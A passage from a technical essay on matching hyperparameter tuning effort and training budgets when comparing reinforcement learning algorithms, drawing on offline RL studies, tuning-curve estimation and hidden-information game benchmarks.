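More recent evidence comes from offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts at a task. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned up to ten algorithms on each of 114 datasets. On the 49 datasets where they could compare their results with runs at published settings, tuning reversed the ranking of two algorithms, IQL and BCQ.

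They also used their sweeps to construct new defaults. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of configurations from many environments, then took the median of each numerical hyperparameter and the most common value of each categorical one. They tested the results on 25 environments that they had left out of the calculation. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the policy that produced the data, the averages (leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the scores) were:

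- 0.47 with the defaults of a popular library;
- 0.70 with the new defaults;
- 0.93 with full tuning for each environment.

The new defaults therefore gained half of what full tuning gained, without any tuning on the new environment.

Omi and colleagues then checked how often a default fell in the region where an environment's good values were concentrated. Depending on the algorithm, the library's defaults fell there 33% to 63% of the time, and Omi and colleagues' own defaults 61% to 83%. Random values from the search range fell there 52% to 63% of the time, so some of the library's defaults were worse than a random guess.

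Offline tasks have no opponent who adapts, so these numbers may not carry over to poker or Dark Hex, but the method would be easy to try. Researchers could pool the five best NFSP configurations from each of four games in the 7,000-run study, take the median of each setting and test the result on the fifth game. Repeating this for all seven algorithms, with each game left out in turn and ten seeds each time, would take 350 runs. NFSP's defaults would then come from games far closer in size to the test game than Leduc is.

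### Checking whether the range was wide enough

If the best configurations cluster at one end of a range, better ones may lie beyond it. A sweep of PPO that started from an entropy coefficient of 0.01 would probably show this pattern, because only its highest value, 0.08, is in the good range. A researcher who noticed this could extend the sweep upwards and correct for the poor starting value.

Rudolph and colleagues report raising the search range for the number of games PSRO uses to train each new strategy, from 125–8,000 to 2,500–160,000. With the original range, the best tenth of configurations had an exploitability at or below a cutoff of 0.72 to 0.80, depending on which of the four board games was played. With the new range, the cutoff was 0.88 to 0.97. One likely reason is that training each strategy for longer leaves time for fewer strategies within ten million steps.

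This makes it unlikely that PSRO lost because its strategies trained too briefly. But the test varied only one of PSRO's eight tuned hyperparameters, and tried only higher values. It did not vary the learning rate, which may have been too high throughout the sweep.

Omi and colleagues checked all their ranges together to see whether they were wide enough. For each of nine algorithms, they calculated the share of configurations with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of either end of its range, and compared that share in the best tenth of configurations with the share in the whole sweep. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so they concluded that the ranges were wide enough. The largest differences were 4.8 points for CQL and 3.1 for ReBRAC.

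A combined check of this kind can easily miss a problem with one hyperparameter. Suppose an algorithm has 12 hyperparameters, each with a 10% chance of falling near an end of its range. About 72% of all configurations will then have at least one hyperparameter near an end. If the best configurations are twice as likely as others to have one particular hyperparameter near an end, their figure rises only to 75%. This difference of about three points is similar to the one for ReBRAC.

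Checking each hyperparameter separately is better. In a sweep like the one by Rudolph and colleagues, if a hyperparameter makes no difference, the lowest and highest of its seven values should each appear about 1.4 times among the ten best configurations. Each has a less than 1% chance of appearing five or more times, so five appearances are a reasonable signal to extend the range at that end. PPO has eight tuned hyperparameters and so 16 ends to check, which gives roughly a 12% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm adds only a few unnecessary runs.

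### Choices that are not numbers

The sweep by Rudolph and colleagues left out categorical choices such as the optimiser, which can greatly affect performance. Castro cites earlier work in which replacing RMSProp with Adam, the same change that helped QMIX, significantly improved DQN on Atari.

Rudolph and colleagues also kept some of PPO's numerical settings fixed. One was λ, the hyperparameter of generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which they set to 0.95 because the games are short. Fan and Farina have since argued that GAE falls short in self-play with hidden information, so PPO might have done even better with a different choice.

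The way an algorithm is connected to the game can also affect its results. In the original MMD experiments, NFSP was given the legal moves, but MMD and PPO were not. When either tried an illegal move, RLlib imposed a small penalty and played a random legal move instead. Sokota and colleagues note that this made the game harder for MMD and PPO. Tuning the learning rates or entropy coefficients would not have removed this difference.

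### A procedure for setting up the sweep

1. **Record where each default came from.** Give the library and version or the paper, the task for which somebody chose the value, and the length of the runs at that time. Say whether that task is also one of the test games. Check that the value has the same meaning in both programs.
2. **Choose every starting point by the same rule.** Either take all the defaults from general-purpose libraries or look for the best published settings for a similar game for every algorithm. If one algorithm has no such settings, run a small preliminary search for it and count the cost.
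3. **Write out the values before training.** This exposes a default of zero, which multiplication cannot change, and rounding that turns several different draws into the same value.
4. **Run the unchanged defaults.** Give them as many seeds as any other configuration and report their results separately.
5. **Check both ends of every range.** Decide in advance how many of the best configurations must lie at an end before the range grows. Apply the rule to every algorithm, and give the others the same number of extra configurations when one range grows.
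6. **Tune the categorical choices or list them as untuned.** Start with the optimiser, and include any rule about illegal moves that differs between the programs.

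## Giving each algorithm the same tuning effort

Once every algorithm has a search range, researchers have to decide how much searching to do for each. They can measure the amount in at least four ways, and giving every algorithm the same amount by one measure usually gives them different amounts by another.

| What is equal | How to count it | Which algorithms benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Configurations tried | Those with slow runs, and those with few hyperparameters that matter |
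| Training steps | Configurations × seeds × steps per run | Those that do a lot of computing for each step |
| Computing time | CPU or GPU hours | Those with quick runs or well-optimised code |
| Human attention | Hours spent choosing ranges, fixing bugs and studying results | Those the researchers already know well |

Rudolph and colleagues gave every algorithm the same 150 tuning runs in each game, with 1.5 billion steps in total. Computing time could still vary a great deal, even within one algorithm. For example, their sweep could set PPO to pass over each batch 32 times instead of the default four, which requires eight times as much network training for the same number of game moves.

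Giving each algorithm the same computing time can also be unfair, because the number of trials that fit in that time depends on how efficiently the algorithm was programmed. Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024), in *ARLBench*, rewrote three single-agent algorithms in a faster software framework and compared them with a popular library. Experiments ran 2.9 times as fast as with the library for DQN, 3.6 times for PPO and 5.8 times for SAC, an algorithm often used for simulated robots. If each algorithm had a fixed number of hours, switching to the new code would multiply SAC's number of trials by about twice as much as DQN's, although neither algorithm had changed.

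Human attention is the hardest kind of tuning effort to measure. Some of the team behind the 7,000-run study had helped design MMD and ESCHER, so they probably needed less time to spot a bad setting in those two. But the team also gave PSRO some extra attention when they widened one of its ranges. Counting hours would capture little of either advantage.

### The expected best of n trials

Any fixed amount of tuning can favour one algorithm, so it helps to compare the algorithms at many amounts. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to do this without extra training. Its examples come from language processing, where higher scores are better, so the version below is adapted for exploitability, where lower is better.

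Suppose a researcher draws $n$ configurations at random, trains each one and keeps the best. The best result is worse than some value $v$ only if all $n$ results are worse than $v$. Since the draws are independent, the probability of this is $P(V>v)^n$, where $V$ is the exploitability of one random configuration. The expected best result is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n]=\sum_v v\,\bigl[P(V\ge v)^n-P(V>v)^n\bigr].$$

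The term in brackets is the probability that the best result is exactly $v$. When exploitability is spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the sum becomes an integral and the answer is simple:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n]=a+\frac{b-a}{n+1}.$$

In a hypothetical example, algorithm A's exploitability is spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.40 across configurations, and algorithm B's from 0.10 to 0.90. The expected lowest exploitability among $n$ randomly chosen configurations is then $0.20+0.20/(n+1)$ for A and $0.10+0.80/(n+1)$ for B.

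| Trials | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | A |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.367 | A |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.233 | level |
| 10 | 0.218 | 0.173 | B |
| 50 | 0.204 | 0.116 | B |

Algorithm A leads when each algorithm gets fewer than five tuning trials, and algorithm B leads when each gets more. A would therefore win in a paper that allowed three trials each, and B would win in one that allowed thirty, even though each paper gave both algorithms the same number of trials.

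The result also depends on whether tuning effort is measured in trials or computing time. Suppose each run of B takes four times as long as a run of A. With 20 trials each, B easily beats A, scoring 0.138 to A's 0.210 (lower is better). With equal computing time, B gets only five trials to A's 20, and A wins with 0.210 to B's 0.233. B doesn't overtake A until there is time for 28 trials of A and seven of B.

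Which algorithm performs better changes with the tuning budget often enough to matter. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random tuning trials on each of two programs that judge the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the better expected result for up to about ten trials, and a neural network was better after that. They also compared three ways of feeding words into a network, this time measuring the budget in hours and days. One was best below two hours, another between about six hours and a day, and the third at ten days.

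A similar case comes from offline reinforcement learning. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) plotted results against the number of trained policies a researcher can test. The ranking of two algorithms, CRR and BREMEN, reversed at a budget of eight policies.

### How far to trust a tuning curve

A tuning curve plots the expected best result against the number of trials. The formula for the expected best result requires the true distribution of results, but researchers have only a sample. The simplest approach, which Dodge and colleagues used, is to treat the sample as the whole distribution.

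The formula makes an algorithm look slightly worse than it is, because it allows for drawing the same trial twice. Suppose three trials gave exploitabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. The formula estimates the expected best of two at 0.278, but counting only pairs of different trials gives 0.233. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) pointed out this bias and derived an unbiased estimate. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which program was better. An unbiased estimate can vary more from sample to sample.

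The choice of estimator matters fairly little. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took existing data on two text classifiers, with about 150 trials of each, and drew samples of 25. From one sample it looked as though the second classifier would eventually overtake the first, and from another that it never would. Changing the estimator made much less difference than changing the sample.

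Lourie and colleagues address this by putting a confidence band around the whole curve. The method first finds upper and lower limits for the share of configurations that score below each possible value. It then raises those limits to the $n$th power to get limits for the best of $n$ configurations. With the simplest band, 25 trials fix these shares only to within 27 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, and 50 trials to within 19. They use a band that is narrower at the extremes, where the best configurations are.

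They also suggest a rule for comparing two curves. The evidence that one algorithm is better is weak if one band excludes the other algorithm's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other algorithm's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap. The rule applies to a sizeable stretch of the curve, so a gap at a single budget doesn't count. They call the rule tentative, but it would improve on comparing two best scores.

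The 7,000-run study already has enough data to draw such curves for hidden-information games without new training, because it tested fifty random configurations of each algorithm in each game. The curves would slightly overstate performance, because each configuration's score comes from three seeds and the luckiest configurations tend to rank first (selection bias). They would still show whether PPO's lead over NFSP exists after five trials or only after fifty.

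### Why fifty trials each is not equal effort

According to a well-known argument, fifty random trials are enough for any algorithm. A random configuration has a 95% chance of missing the best 5%, so the chance that fifty independent ones all miss is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The sweep therefore has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the best 5%, regardless of the number of hyperparameters. *Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) uses this calculation and credits it to earlier work on random search.

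That is because "the best 5%" is a share of the configurations in the search range, so how good they are depends on the range. In the example above, the best 5% of A's configurations have an exploitability below 0.21, and the best 5% of B's are below 0.14. If someone widened B's range to include many hopeless values, the sweep would find a configuration in the best 5% just as often, but the best 5% would be worse.

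Researchers want to know the chance of finding a configuration that reaches a given standard. This chance depends on how many hyperparameters matter. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a simple model. Suppose a configuration is good only if each important hyperparameter falls in one particular half of its range, and the others make no difference. With $m$ important hyperparameters, a fraction $2^{-m}$ of all configurations is good.

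| Hyperparameters that matter | Good configurations | Trials for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance with 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 23 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 766 | 18% |

Fifty trials are therefore plenty for an algorithm with three important hyperparameters and far too few for one with eight.

Experiments by Becktepe and colleagues suggest which of these rows are realistic. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC with 256 configurations each, on ten seeds, in up to 21 single-agent tasks, for a total of over 100,000 runs. The algorithms had 10 to 13 hyperparameters, but in most tasks only two to four of them each accounted for at least 5% of the variation in results. With four, the model gives 47 trials, so a sweep of fifty is about the right size. However, the important hyperparameters differed from task to task, so researchers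 can't save effort by tuning the same four everywhere. The model can also underestimate the number of trials needed, since the good part of a range can be much less than half. If it is a quarter, four important hyperparameters need as many trials as eight do when it is half.

Nobody has published the same analysis for games with hidden information. Encouragingly, PPG and PPO did equally well in the 7,000-run study with fifty trials each, although PPG's sweep had fifteen hyperparameters and PPO's had eight. Most of PPG's extra hyperparameters probably matter little, or their defaults were already good.

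Giving more trials to algorithms with more hyperparameters would reward complexity, even though anyone who later uses such an algorithm has to do the extra tuning too. A better approach, proposed in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. Whoever proposes the method chooses the ranges, which stay the same for every dataset. A range that is too wide then counts as a weakness of the method, because it makes the tuning curve improve slowly.

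### A large test: ten algorithms and 162,864 policies

The best evidence on how tuning effort changes a ranking comes from the offline learning study by Omi and colleagues, published in September 2026. The team trained 162,864 policies and used nearly a million GPU hours, and no game study has tuned its algorithms as heavily. The exact numbers may not carry over to hidden-information games.

The team planned to run 200 tuning trials for each algorithm on each of 114 datasets. Half of the datasets involve continuous control, such as moving a robot arm or walking, and half are Atari games. The team chose settings using random search along with a method that favours regions where earlier trials did well. Even with the study's large amount of computing power, some algorithms got fewer than 200 trials. Based on the published totals, VQ-BeT averaged about 155 trials per dataset in continuous control,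 and BCQ averaged about 152 on Atari.

**The ranking of IQL and BCQ reversed after tuning.** BCQ did better in runs of the inventors' own code, at their recommended settings or the closest published ones. After tuning, IQL did better on both of the study's summary measures. Tuning may not be the whole cause, because the tuned versions came from a different software library, and differences between the programs could also have contributed.

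Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded moves, also did better here than in earlier comparisons, which often placed it near the bottom. It finished around the middle in continuous control, and a version that imitates only the more successful recordings came first on Atari.

In continuous control, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to approach the one found after the full search. A researcher who stopped when the scores levelled off could have found good configurations for every algorithm and still ranked the algorithms in the wrong order.

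On Atari, by contrast, the ranking came close to its final form within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. One likely reason is that the Atari algorithms were easier to rank. There were only five, and BCQ scored 0.05 while the others scored between 0.84 and 0.99. Continuous control had ten algorithms, and several of the best had similar scores, so small gains from further tuning could change their order.

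Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. For hidden-information games, this suggests that 50 trials are probably enough to separate PPO from PSRO, because the gap between them is large. They may not be enough to rank PPO, PPG and MMD, which performed almost equally well.

The team looked at 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Results varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of them, or 83% after removing outlying configurations. Running more seeds of a badly chosen configuration therefore measures that configuration more precisely, but doesn't show how well the algorithm performs when properly tuned.

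But this result depends on how wide the search ranges were. Many of the learning rates could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.01, which is bound to include some terrible configurations. The team also measured seed variation using five seeds on one good configuration per combination, and mediocre configurations may vary more between seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the choice of configuration mattered about as much as the seed. So it makes sense to spend computing time on new configurations early in a search, and on more seeds once only good configurations are left.

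**Small sets of tasks often had a different winner.** An algorithm called ACT came first over all 57 continuous-control datasets. The team then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and counted how often both summary measures put another algorithm first:

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

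With 25 datasets, the share was still about 10%. The team also searched through the subsets and found one in which ACT won by a clear margin, one in which DT did and one in which BCQ did. Each of these subsets had only 10 to 12 datasets, about as many as some well-known papers have used.

All of these subsets used the same well-tuned results, so an unlucky or convenient choice of tasks can skew a comparison even when every algorithm gets equal tuning. The risk is especially high in game studies, which rarely include as many as ten games. It is smaller when one group of algorithms wins on every task, as the policy gradient methods nearly did in the 7,000-run study.

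### Choosing a search method

The same number of trials can also be more or less useful depending on how researchers choose them. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) tested whether automatic search tools could replace the grid searches and hand tuning that most papers relied on.

DEHB was the most successful tool in the tests. It starts many configurations on short runs, gives longer runs to the promising ones and creates new configurations by combining good ones.

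In one experiment, Eimer and colleagues tuned an algorithm called IDAAC on three video games. Its inventors had used 810 runs to tune it, while the search tool DEHB got budgets of 16 and 64 runs. DEHB's settings had a better average rank than the inventors' settings with both budgets, at 1.7 versus 2.0 with 16 runs and 1.0 versus 1.3 with 64. Three games is a small sample, and the run counts may not be exactly comparable, since Eimer and colleagues trained each configuration on five seeds. Random search did worse than the inventors' settings, so the result supports good search tools more than automatic search in general.

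They also found that configurations often did much worse on new seeds. When DEHB tuned PPO on Acrobot, the pendulum task, using one seed, its chosen configurations scored 71 during tuning and 341 on new seeds, where lower is better. Those chosen by random search scored 78 and 137. Tuning with three seeds narrowed the gap for random search, to 88 and 99, but didn't help DEHB. This matters when matching tuning effort because a more powerful search tool can find more configurations that were just lucky on the tuning seeds, as well as more that are actually better. If a paper reports its own algorithm's results on the tuning seeds and its rivals' results on new ones, the comparison is unfair even with equal tuning budgets.

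Their reporting protocol was a useful step forward. It asks researchers to:

- separate the seeds and tasks for tuning from those for testing;
- search every hyperparameter that is likely to matter;
- choose the search method, its budget and the measure of success before starting;
- follow the same procedure for the new algorithm and its rivals;
- publish the ranges, seeds, hardware, code and final configurations.

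An accompanying checklist recommends at least five tuning seeds. Researchers who fill it in also report whether algorithms that share a hyperparameter have the same range for it, and if not, why.

The 7,000-run study follows most of this advice, but it used three tuning seeds and gave algorithms different ranges for shared hyperparameters, such as the learning rate in PPO and NFSP. Different ranges can be reasonable, because the right value depends on the algorithm. The checklist helps by making researchers state that reason publicly.

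Later work makes it less clear which search tool to choose. Becktepe and colleagues gave each of four tools 32 full training runs. One of them, SMAC, models how hyperparameters affect results and uses that model to choose the next trial. SMAC and a variant of it had the best average results, but this was due to how they did on DQN. The four tools did not clearly differ on PPO, and random search did especially well on SAC.

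Using one tuning tool for every algorithm is therefore not completely neutral. In these experiments, switching from random search to SMAC would have helped DQN and done little for SAC. A tool that learns from earlier trials, such as SMAC, works best when similar configurations give similar results. For DQN on one pole-balancing task, Becktepe and colleagues found excellent configurations right next to ones that almost failed.

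The number of trials also affects how the tools rank. Richtr's bachelor's thesis, *Investigating the transferability of Reinforcement learning-based Hyperparameter optimisation methods*, tested tuners that had learned from other tasks. With ten trials, these tuners had an advantage over simpler methods in two environments, but with fifty trials the simpler methods caught up. The search space had only 42 configurations, so fifty trials were enough to try them all.

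Random search is useful for comparing algorithms because its trials are independent, so researchers can estimate the whole tuning curve from a single sweep. With a tool like SMAC or DEHB, each trial depends on the ones before it, so the best-of-$n$ formula no longer applies. Researchers would have to repeat the entire search many times to estimate its average performance.

### How recent papers match their tuning

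Current practice is mixed. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a single-agent study, comes close to the ideal. It gave every method 30 trials with the same search tool, and each trial ran 20 seeds for up to a million steps. Final results came from 50 or 100 new seeds. The study also applied the same stopping rule throughout, ending any trial after 300,000 steps if its recent average was below the median of the completed trials at the same point.

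The paper's own method, EDGE, had two more hyperparameters than the other algorithms, so its 30 trials had to cover a larger space. This disadvantage makes a win for EDGE more convincing. The stopping rule could also affect the comparison because it favours configurations that learn quickly at first. It can drop configurations that start slowly but would have won in the end, and some algorithms may have more of these than others.

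*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) is an example of unequal tuning between two variants of PPO. PPO-Uniform got a grid of 56 configurations, while PPO-EMAg got 200 trials, using a tool that chooses new settings based on earlier results.

The gap between 56 and 200 trials is less unfair than it sounds, because PPO-Uniform's 56 trials covered every combination on its list, and more trials on that list would have added nothing. PPO-EMAg's 200 trials covered less than half of its 420 combinations. The real imbalance is that PPO-EMAg had a longer list. Both variants kept the base learning rate fixed at 0.00025, and the clipping range and batch size were also fixed. PPO-Uniform could have used another 144 trials to search these settings. Without that search, a win for PPO-EMAg could be partly due to its larger set of options.

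Some offline studies now report results for a range of budgets. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* trains many policies with random hyperparameters and records how each does over many test episodes. It then simulates a user who has a limited number of tests and must pick one policy. The user repeatedly tests the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, which is high if the policy has done well or has had few tests. Researchers can repeat the simulation thousands of times without any new training.

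*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) uses this procedure for its method, BGP, on a maze task. With a grid of 60 configurations, the expected success rate was 80% after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200, so a short search gets most of the benefit.

However, these budgets count only the tests, not the training of the policies. That makes sense for a robot that learns from recordings, because each test on the real machine is expensive or risky. In the games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, training takes far longer than measuring exploitability, so a tuning curve should count training runs.

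### A protocol for matched tuning

1. **Choose the unit of effort and report the others.** Equal trials with equal steps per trial are the easiest to check. Publish the CPU or GPU hours for each algorithm as well, so that readers can work out what an equal-time comparison would have looked like.
2. **Use the same search method for every algorithm.** Random search is a good default for a comparison because one sweep gives the whole tuning curve. If a paper uses an adaptive tool, it should repeat the search several times for each algorithm.
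3. **Fix the number of trials and the seeds per trial in advance.** Scores that have levelled off are not a good enough reason to stop early, since the ranking may still be changing. If the researchers later add trials for one algorithm, they should add the same number for all.
4. **Apply one rule for ending bad runs.** Count the steps of unfinished runs too. Let a few of the rejected runs continue to the end for each algorithm, to check that the rule isn't removing slow starters that would have won.
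5. **Consult the rivals' authors before the sweep.** Send them the code, the ranges and the list of games. Ask which hyperparameters matter most and whether the program gives the results they would expect. If they suggest a particular configuration, run it as an extra trial and allow every algorithm one. Say who replied, and say which algorithms had a designer on the team.
6. **Keep a log of work done by hand.** Record every bug fix, every change of range and every preliminary experiment, with the algorithm it was for. A long list for one algorithm and an empty one for another is a warning sign.
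7. **Plot the results against the number of trials.** Show the expected best exploitability from one trial up to the full budget, with a confidence band, for each algorithm and game. Add a second plot against computing time if the algorithms run at different speeds. If two curves cross, give the budget at which they cross and name a winner on each side of it.

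## Setting the training budget: steps, updates, iterations or computing time

In the 7,000-run study, every trial stopped after ten million steps, so each algorithm got the same amount of play. The algorithms could still differ in how much they trained on each move and how long they took to run.

### What ten million steps hold equal

With default settings, PPO updates its network 16 times per batch of 1,024 steps, or about 156,000 times in ten million steps. NFSP runs a round of learning every 64 steps by default, which also makes about 156,000 rounds. But PPO uses data from 256 steps for each update, while NFSP uses data from 128 and updates two networks in every round.

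ESCHER is very different. By default it plays 1,000 games to train its value network and 1,000 to train its regret network, and it updates each network 5,000 times on 2,048 samples. That is five updates per game. If a game lasts ten moves, the three algorithms compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Network updates in ten million steps | Samples per update | Training samples per move played |
|---|---|---|---|
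| PPO | 156,000 | 256 | 4 |
| NFSP, each of its two networks | 156,000 | 128 | 2 |
| ESCHER, both networks together | 5 million | 2,048 | about 1,000 |

The number of updates can vary widely when these defaults are changed. In the sweep by Rudolph and colleagues, PPO could make anywhere from 1,200 to 80 million updates in ten million steps. The minimum comes from long rollouts and one pass over each undivided batch, and the maximum from short rollouts with each batch split into 32 minibatches and passed over 32 times.

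A step budget is a good choice when playing the game takes most of the time, as it does for a robot or a program that learns from matches against people. In simulated Dark Hex, moves take very little computing time, and training the networks probably takes much more. Rudolph and colleagues also report running times and memory use, but only for reference, because both depend on the hardware and on how well each program was optimised.

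It also matters whose moves count as steps. PPO, PPG, MMD and R-NaD train one model that plays both seats, whereas the OpenSpiel versions of NFSP and PSRO train a separate model for each player. If the ten million steps include both players' moves, PPO's network learns from all of them, but each NFSP player makes only about five million. If each NFSP player also counts only its own moves towards the 64 between updates, it updates about 78,000 times instead of 156,000. Rudolph and colleagues don't explain how they count. A factor of two probably wouldn't change the result in the games where NFSP lost badly, but it could in Liar's Dice, where NFSP and PPO were close. Running NFSP for twenty million steps would show whether it does.

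The budget may have hurt R-NaD more. R-NaD is designed to replace its reference strategy repeatedly, and its default schedule has a length of 50,000, but Rudolph and colleagues don't give the unit. If the unit is learning updates, the default run ends before R-NaD replaces its first reference, because ten million steps at 256 samples per update provide at most 39,000 updates. On the same assumption, about 43% of the configurations in the sweep would replace the reference at least once. The others would keep learning in a game altered by one fixed reference, much like MMD with a fixed magnet. Anyone with the code could check the unit quickly, and it would be worth doing before concluding that R-NaD is weaker than MMD.

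### Learning curves that cross

Suppose algorithm A improves quickly but levels off before reaching the equilibrium, while algorithm B improves slowly but keeps getting closer to it. In this invented example, A's exploitability after $t$ million steps is $0.12+0.3/t$ and B's is $0.9/\sqrt{t}$.

| Steps | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 10 million | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 30 million | 0.13 | 0.16 |
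| 51 million | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 million | 0.12 | 0.09 |

A study that stops at ten million steps would report that A is almost twice as good as B, but one that runs to 100 million would report that B wins. Running more seeds at ten million steps would only make A's lead look more certain.

Castro lists Atari experiments that run for anywhere from 100,000 to 50 million steps, and suspects that computing costs and some arbitrariness explain most of these choices. Papers may also count steps differently, as either screen frames or actions, and a learner usually acts once every four frames. Castro cites earlier work in which the ranking of algorithms depended heavily on the length of the experiment, and recommends that authors state the length and explain how it fits their research question. Researchers who study game-solving algorithms have no standard length either, and some later papers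 train for more than ten million steps.

The cut-off also affects which configurations a sweep selects. Mesbahi and colleagues' DQN experiments, described earlier, showed that performance can collapse in long runs when settings are chosen on short ones. The entropy coefficient could cause a milder version of this problem. A high value should help most early in training, so a sweep that ends at ten million steps will tend to select a higher coefficient than one that ends at 100 million.

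A reader also can't always find the result of a short run partway along the curve of a long one. PPO's default in OpenSpiel lowers the learning rate gradually over the planned length of the run, and Rudolph and colleagues' default for NFSP reduces exploration over ten million steps. Halfway through a ten-million-step run, both algorithms are still using mid-run settings. A run planned for five million steps would have finished its adjustments by then and would probably score better.

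### Rainbow, tuned for the wrong length

The best-known dispute of this kind began with *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the algorithm SimPLe. SimPLe learns a model that predicts what the screen will show next, then practises inside that model. It was designed to learn from very little real play, about 100,000 steps or two hours per game. At that budget, it scored better than Rainbow, an improved version of DQN.

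Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow for the comparison by trying twelve configurations on the game of Pong, with five runs each. But those runs lasted up to a million steps, ten times the 100,000 used in the comparison. The winning configuration collected 20,000 steps before it began to learn, and then updated its network once every four steps. This waiting period takes up 2% of a million-step run but 20% of a 100,000-step run, which leaves Rainbow time for only about 20,000 updates.

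*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) changed three of Rainbow's settings. The modified version started learning after 1,600 steps, updated on every step, and looked 20 steps ahead when judging a move instead of three. This gave it about 98,000 updates in 100,000 steps. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps, was about 25% ahead at 100,000, and did better in 17 of the 26 games. With its original settings, which its designers had proposed for runs of 50 million steps, Rainbow did poorly at 100,000 steps.

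Two of the three changes were close to values that Kaiser and colleagues had tried and rejected. Their grid included updating on every step and starting after 500 steps. They needed to choose the winning settings at 100,000 steps, preferably on more games than Pong, because a wider range alone would not have been enough.

The retuned Rainbow's lead over SimPLe is less certain than its improvement from retuning, because van Hasselt and colleagues did not retune SimPLe and don't explain how they picked their three changes. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) compared SimPLe with another retuned Rainbow, called OTRainbow, and found no clear winner at 100,000 steps, or about two hours of real play. However, a full SimPLe run took more than three weeks, while OTRainbow finished within a day. Either might suit someone limited only in play time, but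 OTRainbow is the better choice when computing costs also matter.

The 7,000-run study has a similar mismatch. NFSP's defaults come from a Leduc example that plays 20 million games. Every game has at least two moves, so the example runs for at least 40 million steps, four times the study's budget. Rudolph and colleagues shortened the exploration period to fit the smaller budget but kept the example's other values. The sweep's range may be wide enough to correct for this.

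### PSRO with longer opponent training

PSRO has to divide its budget between training each new strategy well and training many strategies. Its results got worse when Rudolph and colleagues raised the range of training games per strategy from 125–8,000 to 2,500–160,000. For each board game, the table shows the exploitability that the best tenth and the best quarter of fifty configurations reached or beat.

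| Game | Best tenth, original range | Best tenth, longer training | Best quarter, original range | Best quarter, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1 |

With longer training, about three quarters of the configurations did as badly as possible.

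Nobody can win any of these games before the fifth move, so the longer training of 160,000 games takes at least 800,000 steps. A budget of ten million steps allows only about twelve such trainings, or six strategies for each player, so an opponent who knows the mixture has only six fixed strategies to beat.

The number of strategies also depends on what counts as a step. By default, PSRO plays 1,000 extra games for every pair of strategies to measure how they do against each other. Rudolph and colleagues don't say whether these games come out of the ten million steps. If every game lasted five moves, each player could have at most about this many strategies:

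| Training games per strategy | If only training counts | If the measuring games count too |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (default) | 1,000 | 43 |
| 8,000 | 125 | 37 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 29 |
| 160,000 | 6 | 6 |

At the default setting, whether the measuring games count toward the budget changes the limit by a factor of more than twenty. If they count, PSRO uses nearly all of its budget on them, and reducing their number might help more than changing the length of training.

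The range test shows that training each strategy for longer isn't worthwhile within ten million steps, but it doesn't show that this holds for a longer run. With 200 million steps, PSRO could train about a hundred strategies per player for 160,000 games each, even if the games used for measurement counted toward the total. Nobody has published that test in these games. PSRO may be able to learn the game but need a much larger budget than PPO, which would still be a real disadvantage for most users.

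### Tabular solvers, which have no seeds

The cut-off matters even when luck plays no part. Tabular versions of CFR use no random numbers, so a second run gives exactly the same result as the first. Rudolph and colleagues ran several of them for 512 iterations, and their final exploitabilities were:

| Algorithm | 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|
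| CFR | 0.02956 | 0.01078 | 0.01623 |
| CFR+ | 0.00116 | 0.00161 | 0.00049 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.00101 | 0.00041 | 0.00036 |
| Predictive CFR | 0.00118 | 0.00116 | 0.00117 |
| PCFR+ | 0.00061 | 0.00193 | 0.00048 |
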